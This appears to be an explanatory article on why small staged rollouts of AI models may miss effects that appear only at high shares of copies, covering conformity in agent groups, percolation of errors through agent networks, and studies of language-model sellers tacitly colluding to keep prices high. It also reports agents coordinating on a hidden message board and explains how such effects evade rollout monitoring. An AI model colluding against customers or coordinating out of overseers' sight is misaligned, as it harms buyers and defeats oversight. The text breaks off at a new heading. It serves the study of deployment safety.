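# Density thresholds and tipping points that small rollouts of an AI model cannot reveal

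## Staged rollouts and the response curve

A staged rollout releases a new version of software in steps, first to a small part of its users or machines and later to the rest. Engineers also call the early steps a canary release. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's workbook on running large services reliably, defines the practice as a partial and time-limited deployment of a change together with an evaluation of it. Engineers compare the part of the service that receives the change, called the canary, with the remainder, called the control, and then decide whether to continue.

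The steps usually start very low. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a seven-day schedule in which a new version of an app goes to a random sample of users with automatic updates, at 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent. The developer can pause the schedule for up to 30 days. *Staggered Rollout Designs Enable Causal Inference Under Interference Without Network Knowledge* (Cortez, Eichhorn and Yu, 2022) gives the example of a five-day experiment at LinkedIn that runs through 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent. With a schedule like LinkedIn's, the decision about the remaining 80 per cent of the population has to be based on what happened at 20 per cent or less.

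Researchers now recommend the same routine for AI agents. These agents are language models that run in a software loop, planning a step, acting through tools, observing the result and repeating. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes four states for a modified agent: a frozen candidate, a candidate that has passed an audit, a canary with limits on its traffic, permissions or workload, and a committed version. If the canary fails criteria fixed in advance, the operator restores the old configuration. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests triggers for such a rollback, including alerts about leaked data and abnormal patterns of tool calls.

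### What a small rollout catches

Google illustrates the benefit with a defective release that fails 20% of the requests it receives. A full deployment would cause 20% of all requests to fail, but deploying to 5% of traffic raises the overall error rate to only 1%, which an operator watching the whole service might not notice. Separating the errors by version makes the canary's 20% rate stand out against a control with almost no errors. The chapter calls this contrast "a stark illustration of what a full deployment would bring".

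A canary release can measure faults that one agent produces alone, such as a crash, a failed request, a wrong answer or a forbidden tool call. The frequency of these faults per agent does not depend on how many other agents run the same version, so the canary's failure rate directly estimates the rate at full deployment. The main constraint is the volume of data. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 requests will appear about once a day in a canary that handles 1% of a million daily requests, so a rollout of a few days would probably reveal it.

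The chapter also lists conditions that make the comparison unreliable. Performance defects typically appear only under heavy load. Canary and control often share databases and networks, so a bad canary can also slow the control. A canary's response may also change a client's next request, which the control then has to handle. In such cases both groups can get worse together, so Google advises engineers to check absolute measures of service quality as well as the difference between the groups.

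### Share, response curve and total effect

Statisticians call it interference when the treatment of one unit affects the outcome of another. For example, vaccinating one person also protects people who haven't been vaccinated. Agents that trade, negotiate or write to the same files interfere with each other in this sense.

A *copy* is an agent that runs the new model, whatever its prompt or task. The *share*, written p, is the fraction of all agents in the population that are copies, from 0 to 1. The *response curve* F(p) is the average outcome of the whole population, copies and other agents alike, when a share p of its agents are copies. Cortez and colleagues write it as

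F(p) = E[ (1/n) Σ Yᵢ(z) ],

where n is the number of agents, z is the list recording which of them are copies, Yᵢ(z) is the outcome for agent i under that list, and E is the average over all the random ways of choosing the copies. The *total effect* is F(1) − F(0), the difference between full deployment and none. As Cortez-Rodriguez, Eichhorn and Yu (2024), in *Analysis of Two-Stage Rollout Designs with Clustering for Causal Inference*, point out, this is the natural quantity for anyone who must either adopt a change for everyone or keep the status quo.

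The gap between canary and control is a different quantity, as an invented example shows. Suppose that every agent fails on 1% of its tasks, that being a copy adds 2 percentage points, and that dealing with copies adds up to 30 more, in proportion to the fraction of copies among an agent's partners. When copies make up 5% of the population, the control fails on 2.5% of tasks and the canary on 4.5%, a gap of 2 points. At full deployment every agent fails on 33% of its tasks, so the total effect is 32 points. The gap leaves out nearly all of this effect because most of the added failures come from dealing with copies, which the control does too. The total effect can instead be calculated from the population average, which rises from 1% to 2.6% when copies make up 5% of the population. Multiplying that 1.6-point rise by 20 gives exactly 32 points.

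That calculation used the *local density*, the fraction of an agent's partners that are copies. This can differ from the share of copies in the whole population. If a company gives the new model to one department first, agents in that department may deal almost entirely with copies while the company-wide share is still 5%. Random assignment makes such clusters unlikely. At a 5% share, an agent with 20 partners will have one copy among them on average, and the chance that ten or more are copies is about one in 88 million.

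Theorists often simplify further by assuming a *well-mixed population*, in which any agent is equally likely to meet any other. A *mean-field model* is a set of equations that replaces each agent's particular partners with the population average. Local density then equals p everywhere, and one or two equations describe the behaviour of a large population.

### Four shapes of the response curve

The simplest response curve is a straight line, where each additional copy changes the average outcome by the same amount. A 5% rollout then produces 5% of the total effect, so multiplying by 20 gives the effect of a full rollout. The hypothetical case above has this shape even though its agents interfere heavily, so interference alone does not make extrapolation fail.

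The shape of a smooth curve is harder to see from its lower end. If a harm requires two copies of the model to meet, it grows roughly with the square of the model's share of the population. At a 5% share, the harm is about a quarter of one per cent of its level at full rollout, so an analyst who multiplies by 20 will predict only about a twentieth of the full harm. But the curvature is present from the start, and precise enough measurements at several stages would reveal it, since the harm grows sixteenfold as the share grows fourfold from 5% to 20%.

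A response curve with a sharp bend stays nearly flat over a range of small shares, then climbs steeply around a particular value called the *threshold*, or critical share, p_c. Ecologists have studied curves of the same shape in lakes and forests. Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, describe systems that are almost inert over some range of conditions and respond strongly near a critical level. Their horizontal axis is an outside condition, such as the nutrient load in a lake, while for a rollout it is the share of copies. A curve of this shape still has only one outcome for each share.

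The remaining shape is a jump between two stable states. A *stable state* is a condition to which a system returns after a small disturbance, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of all conditions from which the system ends up there. A light switch has two stable states, on and off. The lever springs back after a slight push, but once it is pushed past the midpoint, it snaps to the other side on its own. The lever positions on one side of the midpoint form the basin of "off", and those on the other side form the basin of "on".

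A population of agents may behave like the switch if its members tend to do what the others do. Adding copies can then shrink the basin of the old behaviour until it vanishes or a chance disturbance carries the population out of it. The population then moves by its own dynamics to a different stable state, and the share at which this happens is a *tipping point*. Over some range of shares both states are possible, so the outcome depends on where the population started as well as on p. If a rollout starts at zero, the population stays in the old state for as long as that state lasts. Scheffer and colleagues note that the state of such a system changes little before it tips. In shallow lakes, for example, the water often stays clear as nutrients accumulate and then abruptly turns turbid.

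Averaging across trial populations can hide a jump. If half of the populations tip at some share p and half do not, the average F(p) lies midway between the two outcomes, at a value no single population shows. The results of individual runs are therefore worth keeping alongside their mean.

Groups of language-model agents can have two stable states. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups of 50 agents, all running the same model, that each supported one of two opinions. At each step, one randomly chosen agent saw all the others' opinions and gave its own. With the model Gemma 3 27B and a pair of opposed views on gender and biological sex, groups that started evenly split always moved towards the same view. When 45 of the 50 agents started with the opposite view, virtually every group stayed with it.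 From a start of 35 against 15, some runs moved towards one view and some towards the other. But Gemma always converged on renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting split, and Llama 3.1 8B had only one stable state on the gender and sex pair.

A mean-field model accounts for the pattern. Let m be the balance of opinion, from −1 (all agents hold the second opinion) to 1 (all hold the first). The resting points of the population satisfy

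m = tanh[β(m + h)],

where β measures how strongly an agent follows the majority and h measures the model's own leaning. With β = 2 and no leaning, the equation has stable solutions near 0.96 and −0.96, close to unanimity on either side. Both survive as long as h stays within about 0.27 of zero, and beyond that only the state that agrees with the leaning remains. De Marzo and colleagues fitted β and h for nine models and tested the predicted boundary on 20 randomly chosen opinion pairs per model. It correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed in the contrary state from those on which they returned. The experiment varied the starting opinions and never the share of agents running a given model, so it establishes that such populations can have two stable states and leaves open at what share of copies one would tip.

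### What the share does not measure

Density here means the share of agents that run a given model, which is easily confused with the total number of agents or with crowding in space. Fifty copies among 1,000 agents and 5,000 among 100,000 are both a 5% share, although the total number of agents differs a hundredfold. Some risks may depend on that total. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) predicts that collaborating agents can begin unchecked growth once their number passes a critical size, whatever the mix of models. Traffic engineers measure crowding in vehicles per kilometre of road, and whether a road is jammed or nearly empty, any share of its cars could be running the new model.

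The fraction of *committed agents* is probably the easiest of these to mistake for the share. A committed agent keeps to one choice whatever the others do. De Marzo and colleagues added such agents, which they called "stubborn agents", to some of their simulations. A copy reacts to the agents around it, so it may drop a behaviour when its partners do not join in and take it up again when they do. A population with 5% copies can therefore develop quite differently from one with 5% committed agents.

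### The argument against relying on small shares

Several recent publications warn that testing agents one at a time is not enough. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) write in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, that individually safe agents "do not necessarily compose into a safe multi-agent system". They add that when many agents run from one specification, the same flaw can appear in all of them. Bariach (2026) also argues in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, an essay written with Harry Law, that individually aligned agents may not be aligned as a group.

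These statements concern the step from one agent to many. A staged rollout already takes that step, since it places copies in a live population among real partners. To conclude that the rollout itself may mislead, one needs a more specific argument about shares, with four premises:

1. For some behaviours, the outcome at full share is not a scaled-up version of the outcome at a small share. The response curve bends sharply or jumps.
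2. The threshold lies above the shares tested. A schedule that ends at 20% never crosses a threshold at 40%.
3. Random assignment leaves every neighbourhood near the average share. No part of the population reaches a high local density early and gives a preview of full deployment.
4. Nothing else in small-share data betrays the threshold. Fluctuations, recovery times and the slope of the curve look the same whether or not a threshold lies ahead.

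If all four hold, an uneventful small rollout is weak evidence about full deployment.

An observation is weak evidence of safety if it is about as likely when the system is unsafe as when it is safe. Suppose an operator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and a safe model would pass the rollout without incident 95% of the time. If a single copy can show the fault on its own, and the rollout would expose it 90% of the time, an uneventful rollout lowers the chance of a fault to under 3%. If the fault appears only above an untested threshold and the four premises hold, the faulty model also passes 95% of the time, and the chance stays at 20%.

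## Effects that need every member of a small group to run the same model

Two sellers in a small town can undercut each other or keep their prices high. When they keep prices high without discussing it, economists call this tacit collusion. Suppose a new pricing model keeps prices high only against a rival that runs the same model. Prices then rise only where both sellers use the model, and a market where just one seller uses it looks like any other.

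Other effects may need larger groups. A faulty transaction, for example, may get through only if all three agents that check it share the same blind spot. If each agent is a copy with probability p, independently of the others, a group of k agents consists entirely of copies with probability p^k. When the effect appears at full strength in those groups and nowhere else, the response curve is

F(p) = F(0) + [F(1) − F(0)] p^k.

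The table gives the percentage of the total effect that appears at four shares, and the share at which half of it has appeared.

| Group size k | 5% share | 10% share | 20% share | 50% share | Half the effect at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 1% | 4% | 25% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.001% | 0.03% | 3.1% | 87% |

The curve is smooth and has no threshold. With groups of size k, doubling the share always multiplies the effect by 2^k, so no single share separates a safe range from a dangerous one. There is also no tipping point, because the groups do not affect one another. High prices in one town do not raise prices in the next, and withdrawing copies reduces the effect along the same curve. Still, the lack of a threshold may not help someone who has to decide at a 20% share, because with groups of three, less than 1% of the total effect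 has appeared by then.

### Counting the groups

If 10,000 markets have two sellers each and a random 5% of the 20,000 sellers get the new model, about 25 markets will have two copies, 950 will have one and 9,025 will have none. About 950 of the 1,000 copies will therefore never face another copy.

If profit margins rise by 40% in markets where both sellers are copies, and nowhere else, the average margin across all markets rises by 0.1%. Comparing the canary with the control shows a larger effect, because 5% of the copies are in affected markets and none of the other sellers are. The canary's margins are 2% higher than the control's, a twentieth of the increase that full deployment would bring.

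Agents often have more than two partners, and an effect may need many copies among them without needing all. Suppose that an agent changes its behaviour only if at least 5 of its 10 contacts are copies. The probability of this is

P(p) = Σ C(10, j) p^j (1 − p)^(10−j), summed from j = 5 to 10,

where C(10, j) is the number of ways to choose j contacts out of ten.

| Share of copies | Probability that an agent reacts | Agents reacting, out of 10,000 |
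|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00006 | fewer than 1 |
| 10% | 0.0016 | 16 |
| 20% | 0.033 | about 330 |
| 50% | 0.62 | about 6,200 |

At a 5% share, the behaviour will probably not occur anywhere in a fleet of 10,000. At 20%, it occurs often enough for careful monitoring to detect, so whether the schedule pauses at 5% or 20% matters a good deal for an effect like this.

The same rule, which requires at least half of the contacts to be copies, comes closer to a true threshold as the number of contacts grows. With ten contacts, the probability of reacting rises from 0.37 when copies have a 40% share to 0.83 when they have a 60% share. With 100 contacts, it rises from 0.03 to 0.98 over the same range.

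### Petrol stations in Germany

Field evidence for an effect of this kind comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how margins changed as stations adopted it. Stations must report every price change to a public authority in real time, so the researchers had detailed price records, but they had no list of the stations that used the software.

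The researchers inferred adoption from structural breaks, or abrupt changes in a station's behaviour. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the procedure in a summary with the same title. The team tracked four markers for each station: how many times a day it changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors' changes, and how strongly its prices reacted to shocks in crude oil prices and local weather. For each marker, they found the week with the strongest statistical evidence of a break. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of its four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the breaks fell in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software came onto the market.

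Stations that chose the software may also have differed from the rest in ways that affect margins, such as having a better manager. The researchers accounted for this with an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but is not otherwise linked to a station's margin. Their instrument was the share of the brand's stations that had adopted the software. If a brand's headquarters supports the software, adoption gets cheaper for every station of that brand, whatever its local circumstances.

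Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Adoption by just one station in a two-station market had no effect on margins, as the formula for k = 2 assumes.

The size of the effect is less settled than the pattern. In their summary of the version accepted by the *Journal of Political Economy*, Clark and Ershov report an average rise of roughly 15% from adoption, and almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted. MSI's 2024 announcement of a talk by Ershov, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, gives 30% for those small markets. An early working paper reported 28% for two-station markets where both adopted and an average of 9% across all markets with more than one station. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) still cites those earlier figures.

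Stations in fully adopted markets also became more likely to respond to a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, while their response to price increases did not change. Undercutting is less profitable when the rival follows immediately, so this behaviour may explain why prices stayed up.

The researchers could not see which software each station used, so a market where "all stations adopted" may have contained one product or several. The study therefore shows that the effect needs every seller to use an algorithm, but not whether they must all use the same one. Clark and Ershov call for a census of pricing software to distinguish the two cases.

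### Language models as sellers

Laboratory experiments can control which model each seller runs. Most compare prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price, or Nash price, is the one at which no seller can gain by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is the one that maximizes the sellers' combined profit.

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, built markets of four sellers from four inexpensive models: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. In every period, each seller saw up to 20 past periods of everyone's prices and its own sales and profits, then set a new price. Lee told the sellers to maximise long-run profit but did not tell them how demand worked, and they could not communicate. Lee ran each of 11 model combinations 20 times, for 200 periods per run, and measured the last 50 periods. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly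 price was 2.05. The table's profit index is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

| Sellers in the market | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 |
| 4 Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 |
| 4 Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| 4 GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 |

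These results suggest that the number of copies an effect needs depends on the model. When two Claude sellers replace two of four DeepSeek sellers, the average price rises only about an eighth of the way to the all-Claude price. Most of the rise comes with the last two copies, roughly as it would if the effect needed all four. When two Gemini sellers replace two DeepSeek sellers, the price rises 40% of the way to the all-Gemini price, and the profit index reaches its all-Gemini level. Lee attributes this to opening prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, higher than any other model's average opening price, lowered its price quickly for about 30 periods, and then nearly stopped adjusting it. The other sellers settled near that price.

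GPT-5 nano had a different effect. Its prices kept drifting, and two copies were also enough to keep prices moving even in Gemini's otherwise stable markets. Of the 100 runs with at least one GPT seller, 11 reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without one.

When copies of a model make up a small share of sellers, markets with at least two copies are far more common than markets with four. If 5% of sellers are copies, about 140 of 10,000 four-seller markets will contain at least two. The expected number with four is 0.06, so it would take around 16 rollouts of that size, on average, to produce one all-copy market.

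However, Lee's individual comparisons are uncertain. Outcomes varied widely between runs of the same combination, and on the main statistical test, none of the seven differences between mixed and unmixed markets is significant after correction for multiple testing. Lee also never tested three copies against one other seller, so the effect of going from three copies to four is unknown.

Prices also depend on the number of sellers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested markets in which every seller used DeepSeek-R1 and aimed for long-term profit. Prices ended 22% above the competitive level with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. This helps testing, because the effect was strongest in small groups, which a rollout is most likely to fill entirely with copies of the model.

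That pattern may not hold for other models. Lee's four DeepSeek sellers charged about 13% more than the competitive price, close to the 11% that Keppo and colleagues found with four sellers. But four Claude sellers in the same market charged more than 40% above the competitive price. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar spread when language models wrote fixed pricing rules for two-seller markets. Models with reasoning reached substantially higher prices than human participants did, and models without reasoning reached low prices.

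### Whether mixing models lowers prices

If high prices require identical sellers, mixing models should lower prices. Experiments have given conflicting results, and much of the conflict comes from differences in what each study mixed.

Combining different language models has had little consistent effect. In Lee's markets, the profit index averaged 0.31 with mixed sellers and 0.40 with identical ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only the market with one seller of each model was clearly less profitable than the average for identical sellers. Lee also reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), who paired models from three providers in markets where sellers choose quantities, found broadly similar collusion in mixed and identical pairs. When Keppo and colleagues paired a model of 32 billion parameters with one of 14 billion, the larger model led, the smaller one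 followed, and prices still ended 21% above the competitive level, compared with 22% for the identical pair.

A very different kind of seller disrupts the pattern more. When Keppo and colleagues set a language model against Q-learning, an older method that learns the value of each price by trial and error, prices ended only 2 to 8% above the competitive level. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) added a third seller with random prices to a market of two DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers, and prices fell below the competitive benchmark for a market with such an entrant. German markets with only one adopter are another example, since a human presumably still set prices at the other station.

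Some of the variation is unrelated to the share of copies, since it appears even when both sellers run the same model. When Keppo and colleagues instructed one DeepSeek-R1 seller to aim for long-term profit and the other for immediate profit, the price rise fell from 22% to 10%. Giving one seller less data on its rival's past prices cut it to 7%.

In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that how sellers use a model can determine whether prices stay high. Models that read the full price history and set one price every period sustained high prices against sellers with the same set-up. Models that periodically chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, based on a summary of their own profits moved towards competitive prices. When the two set-ups competed, both sellers' prices could still stay above cost. A market in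 which every seller runs the same model during a rollout therefore provides evidence only about the set-ups customers are using at the time.

A group probably does not need identical models to keep prices high, provided that its members respond to each other in compatible ways. In a staged rollout, the other agents often run an earlier version of the same model. If the two versions are compatible, prices may already be high before the rollout begins, and the upgrade will change little. If they are only partly compatible, markets with one copy of the new version will show part of the effect, which makes it much easier to notice.

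To see how much easier, let a be the effect in two-seller markets with one copy and b the effect in those with two. The response curve becomes

F(p) = F(0) + 2p(1 − p)a + p²b.

Suppose a is a tenth of b. At a 5% share, mixed markets then contribute 0.0095b to the average and all-copy markets contribute 0.0025b, so nearly four fifths of the visible effect comes from mixed markets, where the effect is weak. Multiplying the sum by 20 predicts 24% of the true total, compared with 5% when there is no effect in mixed markets.

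### Looking only at the all-copy groups

One objection is that the 25 markets with two copies already show the effect at full strength, so a tester who looks only at them can see what full deployment would do in every market. Random assignment also makes them a fair sample, so the tester doesn't need the statistical corrections that the German study needed.

The objection is sound in principle, and whether it works in practice depends on the number of such groups. Let δ be the size of the effect and σ the standard deviation of the outcome between groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, against a very large number of groups without copies, a tester needs about

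n = 7.85 (σ/δ)²

all-copy groups. Lee's data give a sense of the scale. The profit index differed by 0.55 between all-Claude and all-DeepSeek markets and had a standard deviation of about 0.4 between DeepSeek runs, so around five all-Claude markets would be enough. Real markets differ in location, customers and costs, which makes σ larger. An effect as large as the standard deviation takes 8 groups, and one half as large takes 32, more than the 25 that the rollout above would produce.

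The table shows how many groups the whole population must contain for a random rollout to produce 8 all-copy groups on average.

| Group size | 5% share | 10% share | 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,200 | 800 | 200 |
| 3 | 64,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 1,280,000 | 80,000 | 5,000 |

The objection therefore mostly holds for pairs. An operator with thousands of two-seller markets can find a strong effect at a 5% share, and one with a few hundred can find it at 20%. For groups of four, the objection mostly fails until the share is well above the early steps of a typical rollout schedule. Deliberately placing copies together would get around the shortage of groups in which every member runs the model. Fitting a polynomial to the population averages would not, because the curvature comes from the same few groups.

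The tester also has to decide which agents form a group, and the operator may not have the records to do so. A company that supplies a pricing model knows its own customers, but it may not know who their competitors are or what software those competitors run. If a competitor gets the same model through another vendor, the supplier will count one copy in that market when there are two.

The tester also has to guess how many copies the effect requires. With ten contacts per agent, the tester could examine agents with at least two copies among their contacts, then at least three, and so on, but each additional comparison raises the odds of a false alarm. At a 5% share, there would also be too little data to continue the search as far as five copies.

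Measuring the wrong outcome can hide the effect even when every member of the group runs the same model. In Lee's all-GPT markets, prices were nearly twice the competitive level, high enough to drive many buyers away. Profits were lower than in competitive markets, so checking profits alone would not have revealed the effect.

Time may be the hardest requirement to meet. In a working paper that preceded the published German study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a market had adopted pricing algorithms. They suggest that the algorithms needed that long to learn that undercutting is unprofitable. Most of Lee's stable markets, by contrast, settled within the first 30 periods, so the delay may be much shorter for language models, which have already been trained on text about price wars. If the delay is close to a year,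 a rollout that goes from 1% to 100% in a week will finish long before any all-copy market has had time to change.

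## Percolation: when scattered copies become one connected network

In many fleets, the agents pass messages, files and tasks to one another, so something that starts with one copy can reach copies that the first one never deals with directly.

Suppose a new model tends to misread dates written in a certain style. Its copies accept wrong dates from one another and pass them on, but older agents notice the mistake and drop it, so the error travels only along chains of copies. A message format that only the new model could read would spread in the same way, as would a plan that only the new model was willing to pass on. Agents do pass plans to one another in practice. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently found one another on a secret message board and organised themselves there.

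*Site percolation* models this situation as a network in which each agent is a point and a line joins any two agents that deal with each other. Removing the agents that are not copies, together with their lines, leaves the copies in *clusters*. Two copies are in the same cluster if a chain of copies connects them. A cluster is *giant* if it holds a fixed fraction of all copies, however large the fleet is. The error cannot leave the cluster where it began, so the size of that cluster limits how far it can spread.

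### The threshold on a random network

In a random network, every pair of agents has the same small chance of being linked. Let c be the mean degree, the average number of partners per agent. If a random share p of the agents are copies, each copy is linked to pc other copies on average. Cohen, Erez and colleagues point out in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* that removing agents at random from such a network leaves another random network with a smaller mean degree.

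An error that starts at one copy reaches pc others in the first step, on average. Each of those has another pc copies among its remaining partners, so the second step adds (pc)², and so on. The average size of the cluster around a copy is therefore

1 + pc + (pc)² + … = 1/(1 − pc), as long as pc is below 1.

Let p be the share of agents that are copies of the model, and c the number of partners each agent has. When p × c exceeds 1, each step from copies to their partners reaches more copies than the last, and a giant cluster appears. The threshold is p_c = 1/c, or 12.5% for a fleet with eight partners per agent.

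Above the threshold, let S be the fraction of copies in the giant cluster. A copy is outside the cluster only if none of its partners is in it. On average it has pcS partners there, and on a random network the chance of having none is exp(−pcS). This gives

S = 1 − exp(−pcS),

which Franchi and Newman (2026), in *Component structure and percolation in block models*, extend to networks with communities. With c = 8 and a 25% share, the equation becomes S = 1 − exp(−2S), and the solution is about 0.80.

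The table shows results for a fleet of 10,000 agents with c = 8. The last column gives the average number of copies that an error can reach if it starts in a randomly chosen copy, including the first copy.

| Share of copies | Copies among a copy's partners | Copies in the giant cluster | Copies an error can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | none | 1.67 |
| 10% | 0.8 | none | 5 |
| 15% | 1.2 | 31% | about 150 |
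| 20% | 1.6 | 64% | about 820 |
| 25% | 2.0 | 80% | about 1,600 |

Doubling the share from 5% to 10% triples the reach of an error, and doubling it again to 20% multiplies the reach by more than 160. The response curve bends sharply at the threshold but does not jump. Just past the threshold, the giant cluster is still small. It contains about 8% of the copies at a 13% share, and it shrinks along the same curve if the operator withdraws copies.

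A schedule that pauses at 20% would reveal this threshold. Fleets with fewer links reach theirs later in the rollout, at 33% with three partners per agent compared with 5% with 20.

Copies may also pass the error on only some of the time. If each link carries it with probability t, the threshold rises to 1/(ct), which follows from a more general result in *Network robustness and fragility*, by Callaway, Newman and colleagues. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) planted false claims in groups of six grok-4.3 agents. A third of the partners who received a claim from its first holder adopted it. With t at one third and eight partners, the threshold would be 37.5%.

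However, that third comes from the design of the experiment. Each agent saw a reliability score for its own information and another for the claim, and always sided with whichever scored higher. The claim scored higher for two agents in six. Niu and colleagues also show that extra partners do not lower the threshold if every sender has a fixed amount of communication to divide among them. For example, an agent limited to four messages a day still sends only four if it goes from eight partners to eighty.

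### When older agents pass the message on

The calculation assumes that older agents always stop the error. Suppose instead that a fraction r of them pass it on just as copies do. The error can then travel through p + (1 − p)r of the fleet, and it spreads widely once this exceeds 1/c. The threshold becomes

p_c = (1/c − r)/(1 − r).

With eight partners per agent, the threshold share of copies falls from 12.5% to 7.9% if 5% of older agents pass the error on, and to 2.8% if 10% do. If more than 12.5% do, there is no threshold, so a single copy could start an error that spreads through much of the fleet. A 1% rollout would probably reveal it.

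So the threshold exists only if older agents block nearly everything. With 20 partners per agent, at least 95% of them must do so.

How likely older agents are to stop the spread depends on what is spreading. A compressed format that they cannot read may well stop with them, unless they forward files unread. A factual error in plain language is less likely to stop, because an earlier version of the same model may be just as likely to accept it. Whether a plan stops depends on how consistently the older model refuses to take part. Niu and colleagues used a single model throughout, so their experiment does not show how much an older version would pass on.

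Older agents can also undermine the threshold without carrying a message far. Cirigliano, Castellano and Timár (2023), in *Extended-range percolation in complex networks*, studied networks in which a signal survives a limited number of inactive points in a row. Imagine that an older agent quotes a copy's note word for word, but that the shorthand in the note is lost once a second older agent summarises it. Copies can then reach each other across one older agent but not across two. For this case Cirigliano and colleagues derive the threshold

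p_c = [1 + b − √((1 + b)² − 4)]/(2b),

where b is the average number of further partners that an agent has when someone reaches it through one of its links. On a random network b equals c, so with eight partners the threshold drops from 12.5% to 1.4%. The reason is that each agent has about 64 partners of partners in addition to its eight partners, and a copy can now reach all 72.

A shared channel has an even stronger effect. If every copy can read and write on the same message board, all the copies form one cluster, no matter what share of the agents they make up or what the older agents do.

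### Fleets with a few highly connected agents

Real agents differ in how many partners they have. A dispatcher that assigns work may deal with hundreds of others, while most of those deal with only a few. Following a link leads to such a hub more often than picking an agent at random does, because more links end there. The average number of further partners at the end of a link is b = (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩, where k is an agent's number of partners and the angle brackets denote averages over the fleet. A giant cluster appears when pb exceeds 1, so the threshold is

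p_c = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩).

Cohen and colleagues derived this condition for any network that is random except for how many partners each agent has. If every agent has exactly eight partners, the threshold is 14.3%. If 90% of agents have 4 partners and 10% have 44, the mean is still eight, but the threshold drops to 4%.

In a heavy-tailed network, a few agents have far more partners than the rest. The standard model is a power law, in which the fraction of agents with k partners is proportional to k^(−α). When the exponent α is 3 or less, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows and the threshold goes to zero, so in a very large fleet of this kind, no share is low enough to be safe.

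Finite networks always have a threshold, and it can be far from zero. For networks with exponents near 2.5, published results differ widely:

- Cohen and colleagues calculated that a network like the Internet, with over a million nodes, stays connected until more than 99% of them are gone, which puts the threshold below 1%.
- Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated language-model agents on a network of 10,000 with between 4 and 100 partners each. The formula gives a threshold of 5.6% there, about half that of a random network with the same mean degree.
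- *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures* puts the threshold at 10% for an Internet-like network in which many nodes have only one link.
- Callaway and colleagues obtained 17% for a network in which very large hubs are rarer than a pure power law implies.

The exponent alone therefore says little about a particular fleet. An operator needs the actual list of how many partners each agent has.

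Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, provides some evidence of how such agents connect. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped replies among 17,417 agents and found that a tenth of them received nearly half of the incoming links. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, fitted power laws with exponents between 1.95 and 2.83 to three versions of the network, although a pure power law described none of them well. A random network with as many links as Hou and Ji counted would have a percolation threshold between 5 and 6%, and the hubs should lower it further. Moltbook's agents also form tight clusters, which the formula ignores. But randomly rewiring the network without changing how many links each agent had left the size of its largest connected part almost unchanged, so the formula may still be a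 fair guide.

When a fleet has hubs, the order of the rollout matters as much as the share of agents upgraded. In the fleet where 10% of agents have 44 partners, a cautious operator might upgrade these hubs last. Copies then connect only through agents with four partners, and the threshold rises from 4% to 67% of the fleet. The rollout can reach 50% without a giant cluster. If the operator then starts on the hubs, upgrading about 11 of the 1,000 hubs in a fleet of 10,000 is enough to create one. Networks can be similarly sensitive to losing hubs. Callaway and colleagues found that removing the best-connected 1% of nodes from a power-law network with exponent 2.7 destroys its giant cluster.

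The curve for a fleet with separate departments may bend more than once. Franchi and Newman give an example with two equal groups and almost no links between them, where members of one group have 20 partners on average and members of the other have two. The giant cluster appears at about 5%, when the dense group connects, then levels off and rises again near 50%, when the sparse group connects. A team that saw the curve flatten at 20% could easily conclude that no second rise was coming.

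### When one partner is not enough

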